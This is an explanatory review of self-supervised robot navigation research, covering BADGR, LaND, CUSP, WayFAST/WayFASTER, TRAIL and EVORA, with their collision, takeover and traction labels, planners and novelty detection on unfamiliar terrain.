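Driving straight usually ended in a crash, so the routes contained obstacles. BADGR matched the lidar system in reaching goals, using only a camera to detect obstacles. Its urban collision labels came from the lidar, so the network had in effect learned to recognise from an image what the lidar would have measured.

BADGR's ride was smoother because its cost function included a term that penalized bumps. Without that term, its ride was slightly rougher than the lidar system's. The term also kept the robot on the paved paths, although nobody had labeled paths in any image.

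Off-road, where the collision labels came from the IMU, BADGR could do better than the lidar system. The lidar system hardly ever crashed, but in tall grass it sometimes failed to reach the goal because it turned a full circle without finding a gap. BADGR almost always reached the goal, driving through passable grass and avoiding trees and patches thick enough to trap it. BADGR was also 1.2 times as fast as the lidar system on average, partly because the lidar system made detours around a few strands of grass. A robot that drove straight at the goal sometimes succeeded but often hit trees or got stuck.

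These tests show that the predictor worked in the kinds of terrain where the robot had collected data. They say little about other places.

### Every trial failed, then every trial succeeded

Kahn and colleagues trained a model only on data from one area, then tested the robot in another. It had to reach a goal without colliding, but it crashed on every trial.

The robot then collected three more hours of data in the new area and labelled them with the same code. It reached the goal on every trial when it used a model trained on both the old and new data. With a model trained only on the new data, it got further before colliding than it had with the first model, but it still failed on most trials.

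The robot succeeded after three more hours of data, with the same camera, label rules and planner. The new area's obstacles were therefore visible to the camera, and the labels could capture them. Much of the first model's error was epistemic, meaning that it came from a lack of data.

The reason the old data helped is less obvious. Three hours at four samples a second give about 43,000 examples, which may be too few to train a network from scratch. Recordings from another area don't include the new obstacles, but they still show where a given turn takes the robot and how an object's appearance changes as the robot approaches. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it. The combined dataset was also larger, and 30 hours from the new area alone might have worked just as well.

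The paper doesn't report the number of trials, so "every trial" could mean five or fifty. The team tested only one new area and one amount of extra data, so it's unclear whether one hour would have been enough, or whether a less familiar place would have needed 30. Because the final test took place in the area where the robot had just spent three hours, it shows that the robot had learned that area, but not that the model had become any better at handling a third one.

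Kahn and colleagues also don't say what caused the crashes. The planner rejects paths with a high predicted chance of collision when it has a better one, so the first model probably scored some real obstacles as safe. But they don't report the probabilities the model predicted before the crashes, so it may instead have predicted a high risk for every candidate path, and the planner chose the one with the lowest. The unfamiliar element could have been the obstacles, the ground around them or the light.

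BADGR did not estimate its own uncertainty, so the robot did not slow down when it entered the new area, and the first sign of a problem was a crash. Kahn and colleagues suggest that future robots should drive more cautiously in unfamiliar places, an idea the group had used in 2017 to make crashes happen at low speed. They also note that each improvement required retraining the network from scratch, a delay that systems such as COTRATE try to avoid by learning while the robot drives.

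### Three places that went well

The same paper reports that BADGR navigated successfully in three environments absent from its training data, ranging from a forest to a group of urban buildings. The model used there was trained on all 42 hours of data, while the model that failed in the new area was trained only on data from its first area. More varied data may explain the difference. The three environments may also have looked more like the training sites, but the paper includes no measure of how different any of the places were.

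These successes are demonstrations, with one illustrated route for each place and no comparison with another system. They show that a camera-based predictor can work somewhere new, but not how often. A robot that fails in half of all new places would still succeed in three out of three about one time in eight, and more often if its developers picked places that suited it. The failure gives firmer support to a narrower conclusion, that good results in one area do not make a predictor safe in the next.

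### Borrowing data from other robots

*Hierarchically Integrated Models* (Kang, Kahn and Levine, 2021), a direct successor to BADGR, splits BADGR's predictor into two networks. The first predicts collisions from an image and a planned series of movements. The second converts a particular robot's commands into movements. Only the second needs data from the robot that will do the driving, so the first can learn from data collected by anything that carries a similar camera.

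Kang and colleagues used 3.7 hours of data from a small indoor robot in an office, 3.5 hours from a Jackal in an urban area, and 1.2 hours from a person who carried a video camera around an industrial site. A person marked the collisions in the video by hand, so those labels were not self-supervised. The table shows how often a Jackal then reached its goal, with 15 trials for each result.

| Data for the collision network | Urban site | Industrial site |
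|---|---|---|
| Office robot | 0% | 0% |
| Jackal in the urban area | 13% | – |
| Person at the industrial site | – | 0% |
| Office robot and Jackal | 100% | 33% |
| All three | 100% | 87% |

The urban results closely resemble BADGR's. Three and a half hours of local data were not enough by themselves, but the robot succeeded on every trial once data from elsewhere was added, even though a different robot had collected that data indoors. At the industrial site, the model without local data succeeded a third of the time, between BADGR's complete failure and its three successes. Just over an hour of local video raised the success rate to 87%. The larger mixtures were both bigger and more varied, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

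Splitting the predictor also made it easier to account for a robot's physical limits. When the team restricted the Jackal's steering to 40% of its normal range, the robot reached the goal in all five trials if the planner used both networks together. It failed in all five if the planner first chose a path from the image and then looked for commands to follow it, because the planner chose turns that were too sharp for the robot. Kang and colleagues expect data to transfer well between ground robots with similar cameras, but not from ground robots to walking ones.

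### Learning from the moment a person takes over

The group also looked for labels that could capture dangers such as traffic. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) had a Jackal drive along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control. Whenever the robot hit something or was about to, drove into the street, or turned into a driveway, the person took over and steered it back to the sidewalk. These takeovers served as the labels, so driving into even a smooth, open street was labeled as bad. The network had the same form as BADGR's, but it predicted only whether the person would have taken over by each future step.

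The dataset covered 17.4 km and contained 1,926 takeovers, or about one every 9 m. Kahn and colleagues made sure half of the examples in each training batch ended in a takeover. When a takeover came before the end of a sequence, they filled the remaining steps with random commands and labelled them as takeovers too. This trained the network to predict that no later command could undo the mistake.

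On 2.3 km of new sidewalks, the robot drove an average of 87.5 m between takeovers. The average was 13.4 m for a network that imitated the good driving in the same data and 2.0 m for an earlier reinforcement learning method, although the team could not reproduce the other two methods exactly. In a separate test on 1.3 km of sidewalk, training the network on recordings from that same stretch raised the average from 101.2 m to 218.3 m, reducing takeovers from about 13 to about six. BADGR's improved model was also tested on a route from its own training data.

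LaND's planner drew 8,192 candidates for each plan. With γ set to 50, a candidate whose reward is 0.1 below the highest gets less than 1% of the best candidate's weight, so the few highest-scoring candidates largely determine the plan.

Takeovers are flawed as labels because people tend to step in late. Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, argue that a person usually judges the driving to be unsafe some time before reaching for the controls. They had three people watch recordings of takeovers and mark the first moment when continuing would lead into the hazard. Their network learned to predict that moment and raise an alarm, leaving the steering to another system.

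They tested CUSP at five new sites with 142 hazards, and set every method's threshold to allow about ten false alarms an hour. CUSP caught 85 of the hazards, while a version of LaND adapted to raise alarms caught 12. LaND's developers built it to choose between steering commands, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage. A fairer test of the labels is to train CUSP's own network on the moment of takeover instead, and that version caught 34 hazards.

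The earlier labels accounted for only part of the improvement. Kang and Seo also gave a marked moment little or no weight in training unless the IMU showed that the robot had begun to tilt. When they weighted all the moments equally, CUSP caught only 45. At the three sites where a person drove the robot, CUSP never caught more than about 60% of the hazards, no matter how many false alarms they allowed. Kang and Seo suggest that the training data may have contained too few examples of the hazards CUSP missed.

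### Getting collisions from elsewhere, 2025 and 2026

Bonilla and colleagues contrast BADGR, which learns from collisions and bumps, with systems that learn from ground a robot has already crossed. Some recent projects predict the results of planned commands, as BADGR does, but don't need a real robot to crash.

One alternative is to collect crash data in a simulator. *Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (Roth, Frey and colleagues, 2025) trained a predictor for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. An expert steered the real robot during data collection, so the real recordings covered only safe paths. The falls and collisions came from thousands of simulated robots. The network takes planned commands, the robot's recent motion and a map of terrain heights, and predicts the robot's future positions and its risk of failure.

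In simulated terrain with stairs and ramps, the network recognised 87% of failures. The planner adds the risks of neighbouring paths to each path's own to reduce the effect of isolated missed failures. It reached the goal in 74% of runs, compared with 49% for a planner that used an earlier predictor and 33% for one that used hand-written rules about terrain shape. Further training on real recordings from forest, snow and pavement cut the errors in predicted position by 30% to 34%. Those recordings contained no dangerous failures, so the predictions of failure on real ground still depend on how realistic the simulated failures were.

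Reinforcement learning in a simulator has also helped a model first trained on existing recordings. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) reports that this training raised the success rate of a version of ViNT, a general navigation model, from 27% to 39% in simulation.

The other alternative is to calculate which paths would have ended in a crash. In *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation*, Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) recorded 278,518 scenes and generated 50 extra paths for each one. They used lidar to measure how close the robot would have come to an obstacle on every path, driven or generated, and labelled a path unsafe if the obstacle was less than 35 cm from the robot's centre. This gave them about 14 million labelled examples. Their network also takes images from the previous two seconds, so it can allow for obstacles that have just left the camera's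 view.

In 90 runs with a Jackal, the new system collided three times, while the team's previous system, which used only the latest image, collided 39 times. Sharma and colleagues had also changed the training and the planner, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the image history. The obstacles were stationary cardboard boxes, which suit labels based on distance. In tall grass, such labels would have the same fault as BADGR's lidar labels.

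## WayFASTER: fallen logs and leaf-covered rocks judged safe

BADGR's hand-written rules for crashes and bumps can miss snow, mud and sand, where a robot can get stuck without a jolt. *WayFAST* (Gasparino, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2022) instead used traction as the label, comparing the robot's actual motion with the motion its software had commanded. The method and its successor, WayFASTER, did well in the group's own tests. But in November 2025, the developers of a rival system, TRAIL, trained WayFASTER on recordings without deliberate collisions, and it failed 14 of 15 field trials. In a simulated forest, it also drove at a fallen log and into a pocket of leaf-covered rocks.

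### Measuring traction

WayFAST uses a simple model of a wheeled robot:

actual speed = μ · commanded speed

actual turning rate = ν · commanded turning rate

Both μ and ν lie between 0 and 1. They are 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and 0 when it is stuck, whether in mud or against a tree.

Suppose the software commands the robot to drive at 1 m/s for two seconds, which should move it 2 m, but GPS shows that it moved only 0.6 m through the snow. The traction label μ is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. If the software commands a 60-degree turn and the robot turns 45 degrees, the label ν is 45 / 60 = 0.75.

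A 20 cm error in the measured distance would shift the first label to 0.2 or 0.4, so the software uses a short series of positions and compass headings rather than just two GPS readings. It finds the path and the values of μ and ν that best fit the series, assuming μ and ν stay constant over that stretch.

These labels need no threshold for what counts as a bump or a collision, and they can distinguish slightly slippery ground from ground that traps the robot. But they record only whether the robot kept moving as commanded. If the robot climbs over a rock without losing speed, the label is close to 1 even if it lands hard.

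### From a path to an image or a map

Gasparino and colleagues drove a small wheeled robot, the TerraSentia, through woods and around buildings for about two hours and collected 15,000 images. For each image, the software projected the robot's later path onto it and labelled that strip with the measured traction. If the robot ran into a tree, the strip ended in low values on the trunk. The network learned to predict these values from colour and depth images, and training ignored every pixel outside the strip.

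The robot was seldom stuck, so low labels were rare. To stop the network from neglecting them, the team divided the traction scale into five equal intervals and multiplied each training error by

weight = (1 − P) / 4

where P is the share of labels in that interval. For example, if 90% of labels lie between 0.8 and 1, each has a weight of 0.025. If only 2% lie between 0.2 and 0.4, the snow label of 0.3 has a weight of 0.245, almost ten times as much. The weights can't help if the robot has never been stuck, because there are then no low labels to emphasise.

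*WayFASTER* (Gasparino, Sivakumar and Chowdhary, 2024) changed the output from a marked-up image to a map of the ground seen from above. The network combines a series of colour and depth images, so the map can still show a tree that has just left the camera's view. Training compares the map's value at each point on the robot's path with the traction measured there. The team also blanked out one of the network's depth inputs 30% of the time so that the network would learn from colour too. The dataset covered about nine hours of driving, or 65,000 pairs of images, including the recordings from WayFAST. On recordings held back from training, the average error in traction was 0.095, compared with 0.125 for a version that used a single image and lacked that depth input.

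### Planning with traction

Both systems use a sampling planner based on MPPI. WayFAST's planner tries more than 4,000 command sequences about ten times a second. For each one, it looks up the predicted traction at the robot's position, multiplies the commanded speed by that value to find the next position, and repeats. In WayFASTER, the cost of a sequence is roughly

cost = distance from the goal + control effort − W₁ · (sum of μ) − W₂ · (sum of ν)

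where W₁ and W₂ set how strongly the planner prefers good traction.

If the network correctly gives a log a traction of 0, the planner's simulated robot stops there and gets no closer to the goal. If the network gives the log 0.95 instead, the planner predicts that a command of 1 m/s will carry the robot 1.9 m in two seconds, straight through the log. This error lowers the planner's cost function in two ways, by making the route look faster and by increasing the reward for good traction.

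### What the two systems could do

In a forest-like area, WayFAST and a lidar system with a much wider view each reached the goal in four of five runs, while BADGR never reached it. Gasparino and colleagues suggest that their dataset was too small for BADGR, which has to learn how the robot moves as well as what the ground is like. BADGR's developers had used 42 hours of data.

On snow, WayFAST reached the goal four times in five, while the lidar system got stuck every time because the snow was shaped much like ordinary ground. Firm and soft snow can look the same to the camera, and adding recordings of snow to the training data did not solve this problem.

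WayFAST was tested among brick walls unlike anything in its training data. It succeeded in all five runs with depth images and in three of five without them. Depth seems to have helped with unfamiliar obstacles, but five runs are too few to be sure.

Gasparino and colleagues then tested WayFASTER on a route with a sharp turn and grass as tall as the robot. WayFASTER and a lidar system completed all five runs. The lidar system took 201 seconds on average because it went around the grass, while WayFASTER took 118. WayFAST completed only one run and often failed at the turn, possibly because obstacles left its narrow field of view. WayFASTER also completed all five runs of a 180 m route through forest.

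### A simulated forest

TRAIL predicts how bumpy the ground will be, using vertical acceleration as the measure, and also predicts a risk based on the ground's shape. It first finds a complete path to the goal on the risk map, then adjusts the path and speed to reduce travel time and jolts. Leaving aside limits on speed in curves, its preferred speed is

v = √(w₁ / (w₂ · bᵃ))

where b is the predicted bumpiness, w₁ and w₂ are the weights on travel time and bumps, and a sets how strongly the robot reacts to bumps. If a is 2, doubling the bumpiness halves the speed.

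The developers compared TRAIL with WayFASTER and a geometric system that estimated risk from steps, slopes and curvature. WayFASTER and the geometric system both used MPPI. All three systems learned from about 1,600 seconds of simulated driving through grassland and forest, a twentieth of the driving time used to train the original WayFASTER. During that simulated driving, the robot ran into small rocks and bushes but avoided trees and large obstacles.

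The simulated forest had four test areas with two routes each, and each system drove every route three times. The table shows how many of each system's six runs in each area reached the goal.

| Area | WayFASTER | Geometric | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: trees and tall grass | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| II: tall grass | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| III: a log among grass and bushes | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| IV: leaf-covered rocks and a tree | 0 | 2 | 6 |
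| Total (of 24) | 9 | 15 | 23 |

In area I, WayFASTER predicted that a tree was passable. The geometric system made the opposite mistake and took long, wavering detours around tall grass. On one route it needed 44 seconds, while TRAIL needed 11.5. BADGR had learned from collisions to drive through such grass.

WayFASTER failed three times in area III, each time on the route with the log, which it treated as passable. On the same route, the geometric system treated the surrounding grass and bushes as obstacles and found no way through. TRAIL reached the goal in two of three runs. Its developers blame the failed run on an error in the robot's position estimate, but that error arose after a wheel had struck the trunk, so TRAIL had already driven too close.

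In area IV, WayFASTER failed to detect the leaf-covered rocks and drove into a dead end among them. The geometric system was too cautious and got stuck in four of its six runs.

In a separate grassland test, WayFASTER detected a rock hidden in tall grass but clipped it. The robot's peak vertical acceleration averaged 43 m/s² with WayFASTER, compared with 4 m/s² with TRAIL. Traction labels are poorly suited to preventing this kind of jolt, because a robot can hit a rock hard and still keep moving.

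### The field trials

The field trials used an AgileX Scout Mini, a small wheeled robot with a stereo camera and lidar. Its position estimates drifted too much to produce reliable labels, so the team collected the training data with a heavier Clearpath Husky in a similar area. The dataset had fewer than 2,000 samples and covered dirt, pavement, tall grass, roots and fallen branches, but it included no deliberate collisions with trees.

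Each system ran three trials in each of five experiments, with goals about 9 m away. The team stopped a trial and counted it as a failure if the robot reached a position it could not recover from, such as against a tree trunk.

| Experiment | WayFASTER | Geometric | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: trunks and roots | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| II: tall vegetation | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| III: both | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| IV: trunks and roots | 0 | 3 | 3 |
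| V: both | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total (of 15) | 1 | 4 | 13 |

WayFASTER failed every trial in the four experiments with trunks. Its two failures in experiment II were also collisions, both with a thin tree. The geometric system failed every trial that involved tall vegetation. In experiment I, the geometric system kept switching between passing a tree on the left and on the right because its planner sampled paths on both sides. In experiment V, WayFASTER and the geometric system both got stuck in twigs that looked much like dry grass, while TRAIL took a detour along a paved road.

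Three trials are too few to draw much from any single experiment. A system that succeeds 60% of the time would fail three trials in a row about one time in 16. The difference between one success and 13 is much harder to attribute to chance, but TRAIL's developers chose the routes and trained the rival systems.

They also drove TRAIL alone along a 370 m route, where people had to intervene eight times. Three interventions were for safety, two of them because of small trees that neither the camera nor the lidar could detect. The other five were on wet ground where the wheels slipped. The developers blame the tyres but also suggest collecting training data on wet ground. Traction labels are designed to identify ground that is smooth but slippery, which bumpiness labels can't do.

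### Did WayFASTER lack the right training samples?

The TRAIL paper says that WayFASTER treated the simulated tree as passable because its training data had no similar samples, and in particular no collisions with such objects. This is plausible because a robot that never touches a tree never records a low traction label there. If almost every label is close to 1, a network can keep its training error small by predicting high traction everywhere. WayFASTER's earlier success in forest is also consistent with this explanation, since its original training data included collisions.

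The comparison doesn't establish this explanation, however, because the team did not isolate the effect of the training data, as Kahn and colleagues had done with BADGR. The WayFASTER team could have recorded the robot running into logs and trees, retrained the model with that data and repeated the same routes.

TRAIL learned from the same recordings but avoided the trees. It also learned risk from the shape of the ground, and a tree trunk has a risky shape even if no robot has hit it. The missing collisions therefore mattered only because WayFASTER's labels depended on contact. The developers also attribute WayFASTER's weakness to labels that cover too little of each scene. *W-RIZZ* (2024), which presents a way of learning traversability from people's comparisons, likewise notes that self-supervised methods typically leave part of each training image unlabelled.

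The planner also made a difference. In another simulated test, the team combined TRAIL's bumpiness predictions with an MPPI planner that started from the same kind of complete path as TRAIL. In the area with leaf-covered rocks, this version reached the goal in one of six runs, while the full system reached it in all six. The developers attribute TRAIL's better field results to its full-path planning and speed control, not its training data.

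Collecting the field data with a different robot may have put WayFASTER at a further disadvantage. The Husky is heavier and grips better than the Scout Mini, so it could have recorded high traction on branches that would stop the smaller robot. According to the TRAIL paper, the change of robot did not noticeably affect TRAIL, partly because the system relies on differences in bumpiness from place to place rather than on exact values. WayFASTER's planner, by contrast, uses the traction values directly to predict how far the robot will move.

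In September 2026, Bonilla and colleagues wrote that nobody had compared the existing self-supervised methods, including WayFAST and WayFASTER, using the same data, image network and test procedure. The TRAIL comparison used the same data but different image networks and planners.

Capezzuto, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments*, avoided the problem of retraining a rival by testing the published WayFAST networks, though they too were promoting their own method. They used scenes where people had drawn suitable paths, and measured how well each network ranked the path above the rest of the image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. WayFAST scored 0.525 with colour alone and 0.791 with depth. In a rocky passage, both versions gave high scores to some of the surrounding rock, so WayFAST could be too optimistic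 in unfamiliar scenes even after training on its developers' own data. The ranking scores alone don't show this, because ground outside a drawn path may also be safe.

More collisions in the training data might well have taught WayFASTER to recognise logs, but the leaf-covered rocks are harder to recognise because, in the simulated forest, they looked just like the ground around them, unlike most rocks in the training data. Even after the robot had hit some of them, camera images could not distinguish those patches of leaves from safe ones, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Depth images or lidar could help only where a rock raises the leaves enough to change the shape of the ground.

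## EVORA: avoiding terrain unlike the training data

Training on more collisions might have helped WayFASTER, but a robot can't safely collect examples of every accident. EVORA, by Cai and colleagues, instead checks whether the ground ahead resembles the training data and steers around ground that doesn't, however good its predicted traction. In simulation, this raised the success rate by up to 30% on routes chosen to expose the danger of unfamiliar terrain. The approach shares a weakness with earlier, simpler detectors, because unfamiliar things are often harmless and dangerous things can look familiar.

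### Recognising an unfamiliar image

In Richter and Roy's *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017), a robot used a neural network to predict collisions from camera images when its surroundings were familiar. In unfamiliar surroundings, it switched to a cautious behaviour that needed no training. It used a second network, an autoencoder, to decide when to switch.

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. Its middle layer is much smaller than the image, so the network has to compress the image and rebuild it from the compressed version. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) explains why this helps to detect novelty: a network that has learned to compress one kind of image should make large errors when it rebuilds another kind. The usual measure is the average squared difference between the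 pixels:

error = (1/K) · Σ (xₖ − yₖ)²

Here xₖ is pixel k in the camera image, yₖ is the same pixel in the rebuilt image, and K is the number of pixels. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) reports that Richter and Roy set the limit at the 99th percentile of the errors on their training images. With 10,000 training images, the 100 largest errors would be above the limit, and the robot would return to its cautious behaviour whenever a new image's error exceeded it.

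The learned predictor was worthwhile because it made the robot faster. In his 2017 doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter explains that conventional planners keep to areas the robot has already mapped. If a robot brakes at a rate a and must be able to stop within a mapped distance d, its top speed is √(2ad). With 5 m of mapped floor and braking at 2 m/s², that is about 4.5 m/s. An image often shows that a corridor continues well past the point where the map becomes unreliable, so an image-based predictor can allow more speed. To go 50% faster under this formula, the robot would have to rely on 2.25 times the distance.

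Richter and Roy report a 50% gain in speed over the cautious behaviour alone in familiar types of environment. In new types, the robot reverted to the cautious behaviour and collected training data so that it could later drive fast there too. According to Richter's thesis, the robot could also start with no training.

Richter and Roy used an autoencoder because they doubted that ensembles, bootstrapping or dropout would give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very unlike the training data. The 2026 tests of world models suggest this doubt was justified, since ensemble disagreement far from the training data hardly predicted error. Richter and Roy also wrote that their robot could go into arbitrary environments without concern for whether its training was appropriate. That would require the autoencoder to flag every change that matters, and several later experiments cast doubt on whether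 it can.

### Novelty is a poor guide to danger

Richter and Roy worked with a model race car in a hallway, where most images look alike. They also showed that an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits could identify letters as novel. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, reproduced the letter result but argued that it depended on letters and digits looking very different. They made the task harder by training on seven of the ten digits and treating the other three as novel too. The original method missed significantly more novel images than either of their two versions. Both versions use an autoencoder whose structure reflects the classes to be recognised, and the better one also replaces the pixel error with a measure of how reconstruction affects the final classification. The better version caught every novel image in this experiment,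 but forest images would be a much harder test than digits.

In one example from traffic, two pictures of pedestrians near a zebra crossing look similar, but the car must stop in one and can drive on in the other. The leaf-covered rocks that trapped the robot running WayFASTER pose the same problem. An autoencoder trained on leaf litter would probably reconstruct images of them well.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite fault when they trained the autoencoder on 80% of a collection of more than 45,000 images from real drives in California. It produced blurry copies of both familiar and unfamiliar scenes, so the errors no longer separated the two. Richter and Roy had warned that pixel errors would work poorly on more varied images. Pixel errors also do not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. In one example, a brightened road image had an error of 90.6 and a noisy one 91.7, although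 the brightened image kept nearly all of its structure.

To address this, Chen and colleagues kept only the parts of each image that most influenced the steering network, such as the edges of the road, and compared structure instead of individual pixels. Their detector then flagged all 500 test images from an indoor track for model cars as novel. However, an indoor track is easy to distinguish from a Californian street, and a robot more often has to distinguish between patches of undergrowth.

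In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018), Kahn's group at Berkeley measured how much novelty detection helps prevent crashes. They trained a collision predictor on 53,018 short drives by a radio-controlled car in one building and tested it on 29,138 from another. The car would call for human help when a rule predicted trouble, and the team assumed this help would always prevent the crash. Calling constantly would prevent every crash but leave the car with no autonomy, so they compared the rules at equal levels of autonomy. The table gives the percentage of crashes prevented.

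| Rule for calling for help | Autonomous 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the image | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| One collision predictor | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Ensemble of predictors | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble with redrawn images | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

Calling for help at random would avert roughly 50%, 30% and 10% of crashes, so the novelty rule did worse than chance. Its scores for the two buildings overlapped heavily, and many of the differences it detected were unrelated to collisions. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a robot trained under white ceilings, for which a black ceiling makes every image novel but doesn't affect the driving.

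The last row of the table shows the paper's own method, which redraws the new image several times in the style of the training data and passes each version to the predictors. The car drives on if the collision predictions agree, as they do when the versions differ only in the colour of the ceiling. It requests help if the predictions conflict, as they do when an unfamiliar object becomes a wall in one version and open floor in another. The method helped the ensemble slightly at lower levels of autonomy and not at all at 90%.

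This was not a direct test of Richter and Roy's system. The novelty rule used a related type of autoencoder but a different score, and Richter and Roy's robot slows down instead of calling for help, so false alarms are less disruptive. Still, the result strongly supports measuring novelty in features that matter to the task, as EVORA does.

### A range of traction values for each patch

By 2020 researchers had moved from images of corridors to terrain. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020), for example, combined several kinds of sensor data to detect anomalous ground. EVORA judges terrain one patch at a time, so the robot can avoid an unfamiliar patch and still use its predictions for the rest of the scene.

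The system first builds a map in which each cell has a height and a category. A segmentation program sorts the pixels of each camera image into 24 categories, such as grass and mulch, and the software attaches these categories to the points measured by lidar. The traction network takes a small patch of this map as input, rather than the camera image.

To collect labels, the team drove a Clearpath Husky for ten minutes and recorded its traction 20 times a second. WayFAST had learned a single traction value for each place, whereas EVORA learned a distribution of values. Cai and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and counted how many measurements in each cell fell into each bin. The network learned to predict the share of measurements in each bin, separately for driving forward and for turning. For a patch of bushes, it might predict a 50% chance of traction near 0.9 and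 a 50% chance of traction near 0.

The usual training loss for such predictions, cross-entropy, ignores the order of the bins. Suppose there are five bins, centred on 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the true traction is always 0.9. One network puts half its probability on 0.9 and half on 0.7, while another puts half on 0.9 and half on 0.1. Cross-entropy is 0.69 for both, although the second network's mistake is far worse for a robot.

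Cai and colleagues therefore added a term based on the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match another. To compute the squared distance, the software adds up the shares from the lowest bin upwards, then sums the squared differences between the predicted and true running totals. The first network's running total is off by 0.5 in one bin, which gives an error of 0.25, while the second network's is off by 0.5 in four bins, which gives an error of 1.

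### Why the average fails in vegetation

Suppose a robot can cross 4 m of bushes at a commanded speed of 2 m/s or take a detour that lasts 5 seconds. The bushes have a traction of 0.9 half the time and 0 the other half. A planner that uses the average, 0.45, predicts that the robot will cross at 0.9 m/s in about 4.4 seconds, so it chooses the bushes. But the robot has a 50% chance of crossing in 2.2 seconds and a 50% chance of getting stuck.

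The problem gets worse as the route crosses more clumps. If it crosses three with independent odds, the robot has only a one in eight chance of getting through, but the average traction on each clump is still 0.45.

EVORA's planner simulates each candidate path with the CVaR of traction, which is the average over the worst outcomes, instead of the average over all outcomes. If it uses the worst 80% of outcomes, the traction of the bushes falls to about 0.34, the crossing takes 5.9 seconds and the planner chooses the detour. If it uses only the worst 40%, the traction is 0 and the simulated robot stops in the bushes.

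The team tested this by racing a small car indoors on a course with artificial turf, fake trees and a shortcut through the vegetation. A planner that used average traction, as WayFAST does, always turned too late for the shortcut because it did not account for the risk that the car would turn less sharply than commanded. When EVORA's planner used the worst 80% of predicted outcomes, it completed all five of its races and had the best times.

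In simulation, too, planning with CVaR beat planning with the average. But when vegetation covered 70% of the central zone, a simpler planner with a heavy penalty for all vegetation reached the goal most often, because it never entered vegetation. CVaR suits tasks where some failures are acceptable in return for speed. Reducing the share of worst outcomes that CVaR averages over eventually made performance worse, because the simulated robot hardly moved and the planner could no longer find a route to the goal.

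### Measuring how familiar a patch is

CVaR doesn't help when the predicted distribution is wrong because the training data contained nothing similar. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate how closely a terrain patch resembles the training patches. They base the estimate on the patch's features, which are the numbers an inner layer of the traction network computes from it. These features reflect the information the network uses to predict traction.

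A further network, called a normalizing flow, estimates the density of the training data around any set of features. It does so by transforming the complicated cloud of training examples into a simple bell-shaped one through reversible steps. A high density means that many training patches had similar features. The software converts the density p of a new patch into a confidence score:

g = (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

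where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest densities among the training patches. If these are 0.2 and 4.2, a patch with a density of 1.2 scores 0.25. A patch with a density of 0.1 has a negative score, so it is less familiar than anything in the training data. The user chooses a threshold, and terrain below it counts as OOD.

The density also affects the traction prediction. EVORA starts from a flat distribution, in which every traction value is equally likely, and mixes in the network's prediction according to the evidence n, which is proportional to the density. With 20 bins, the mixture is

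prediction = (20 · flat + n · network) / (20 + n)

When n is 180, the network's output makes up 90% of the mixture. When n is close to 0, the mixture is almost entirely the flat distribution, whose worst fifth has an average traction of 0.1. A planner that averages only the worst fifth of outcomes would therefore avoid unfamiliar ground even without a threshold. But one that averages the worst 90% would assume a traction of 0.45 and might drive onto it. Cai and colleagues add a large penalty to any path that enters OOD terrain, whatever its predicted traction.

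The density estimate depends on how the networks learn. If the traction network trains first by itself, it can discard any detail that doesn't affect traction in the training data, and an unfamiliar patch may then end up with familiar features. Cai and colleagues instead train both networks together, with a version of the earth mover's error that also takes account of evidence. Their formula can be rearranged as

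error = squared distance + Σ c(1 − c) / (β + 1)

The sum runs over the bins, c is the predicted share of traction values up to each bin, and β is the total evidence, including the 20 from the flat distribution. The second term shrinks as the evidence grows, so training raises the density around the training patches. Because a density has a fixed total, this lowers it elsewhere.

### The synthetic benchmark

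To test the detector against known answers, the team generated artificial landscapes of dirt and vegetation, each 30 m across. They used five for training, 20 for testing accuracy and 40 for testing OOD detection. The simulated robot measured traction only along a circular path in each training landscape, much as a real robot covers only a strip of ground. Slopes and heights absent from the training data counted as OOD.

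The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD patch as less familiar than a random in-distribution patch. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures after the ± sign show how much the results varied across training runs with different random starting values.

| Training method | AUC | Traction error |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, with evidence in the error | 0.834 ± 0.07 | 0.204 ± 0.01 |
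| Joint, without evidence in the error | 0.802 ± 0.04 | 0.236 ± 0.02 |
| Separate, without evidence in the error | 0.665 ± 0.14 | 0.228 ± 0.03 |

Joint training accounts for most of the improvement in detection. Adding evidence to the error raised the AUC by only 0.032, less than the variation between runs, but it clearly reduced the error in traction. Even the best detector ranks about one pair in six in the wrong order. The test setting was also favourable, with only two kinds of ground and no mistakes in the map.

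### More data, worse predictions

On the same benchmark, Cai and colleagues multiplied the number of traction measurements by up to 10,000. With some of the training losses they compared, predictions for the test landscapes got worse. Accuracy on held-out parts of the training landscapes didn't fall, so they attribute the decline to the difference between the training and test terrain.

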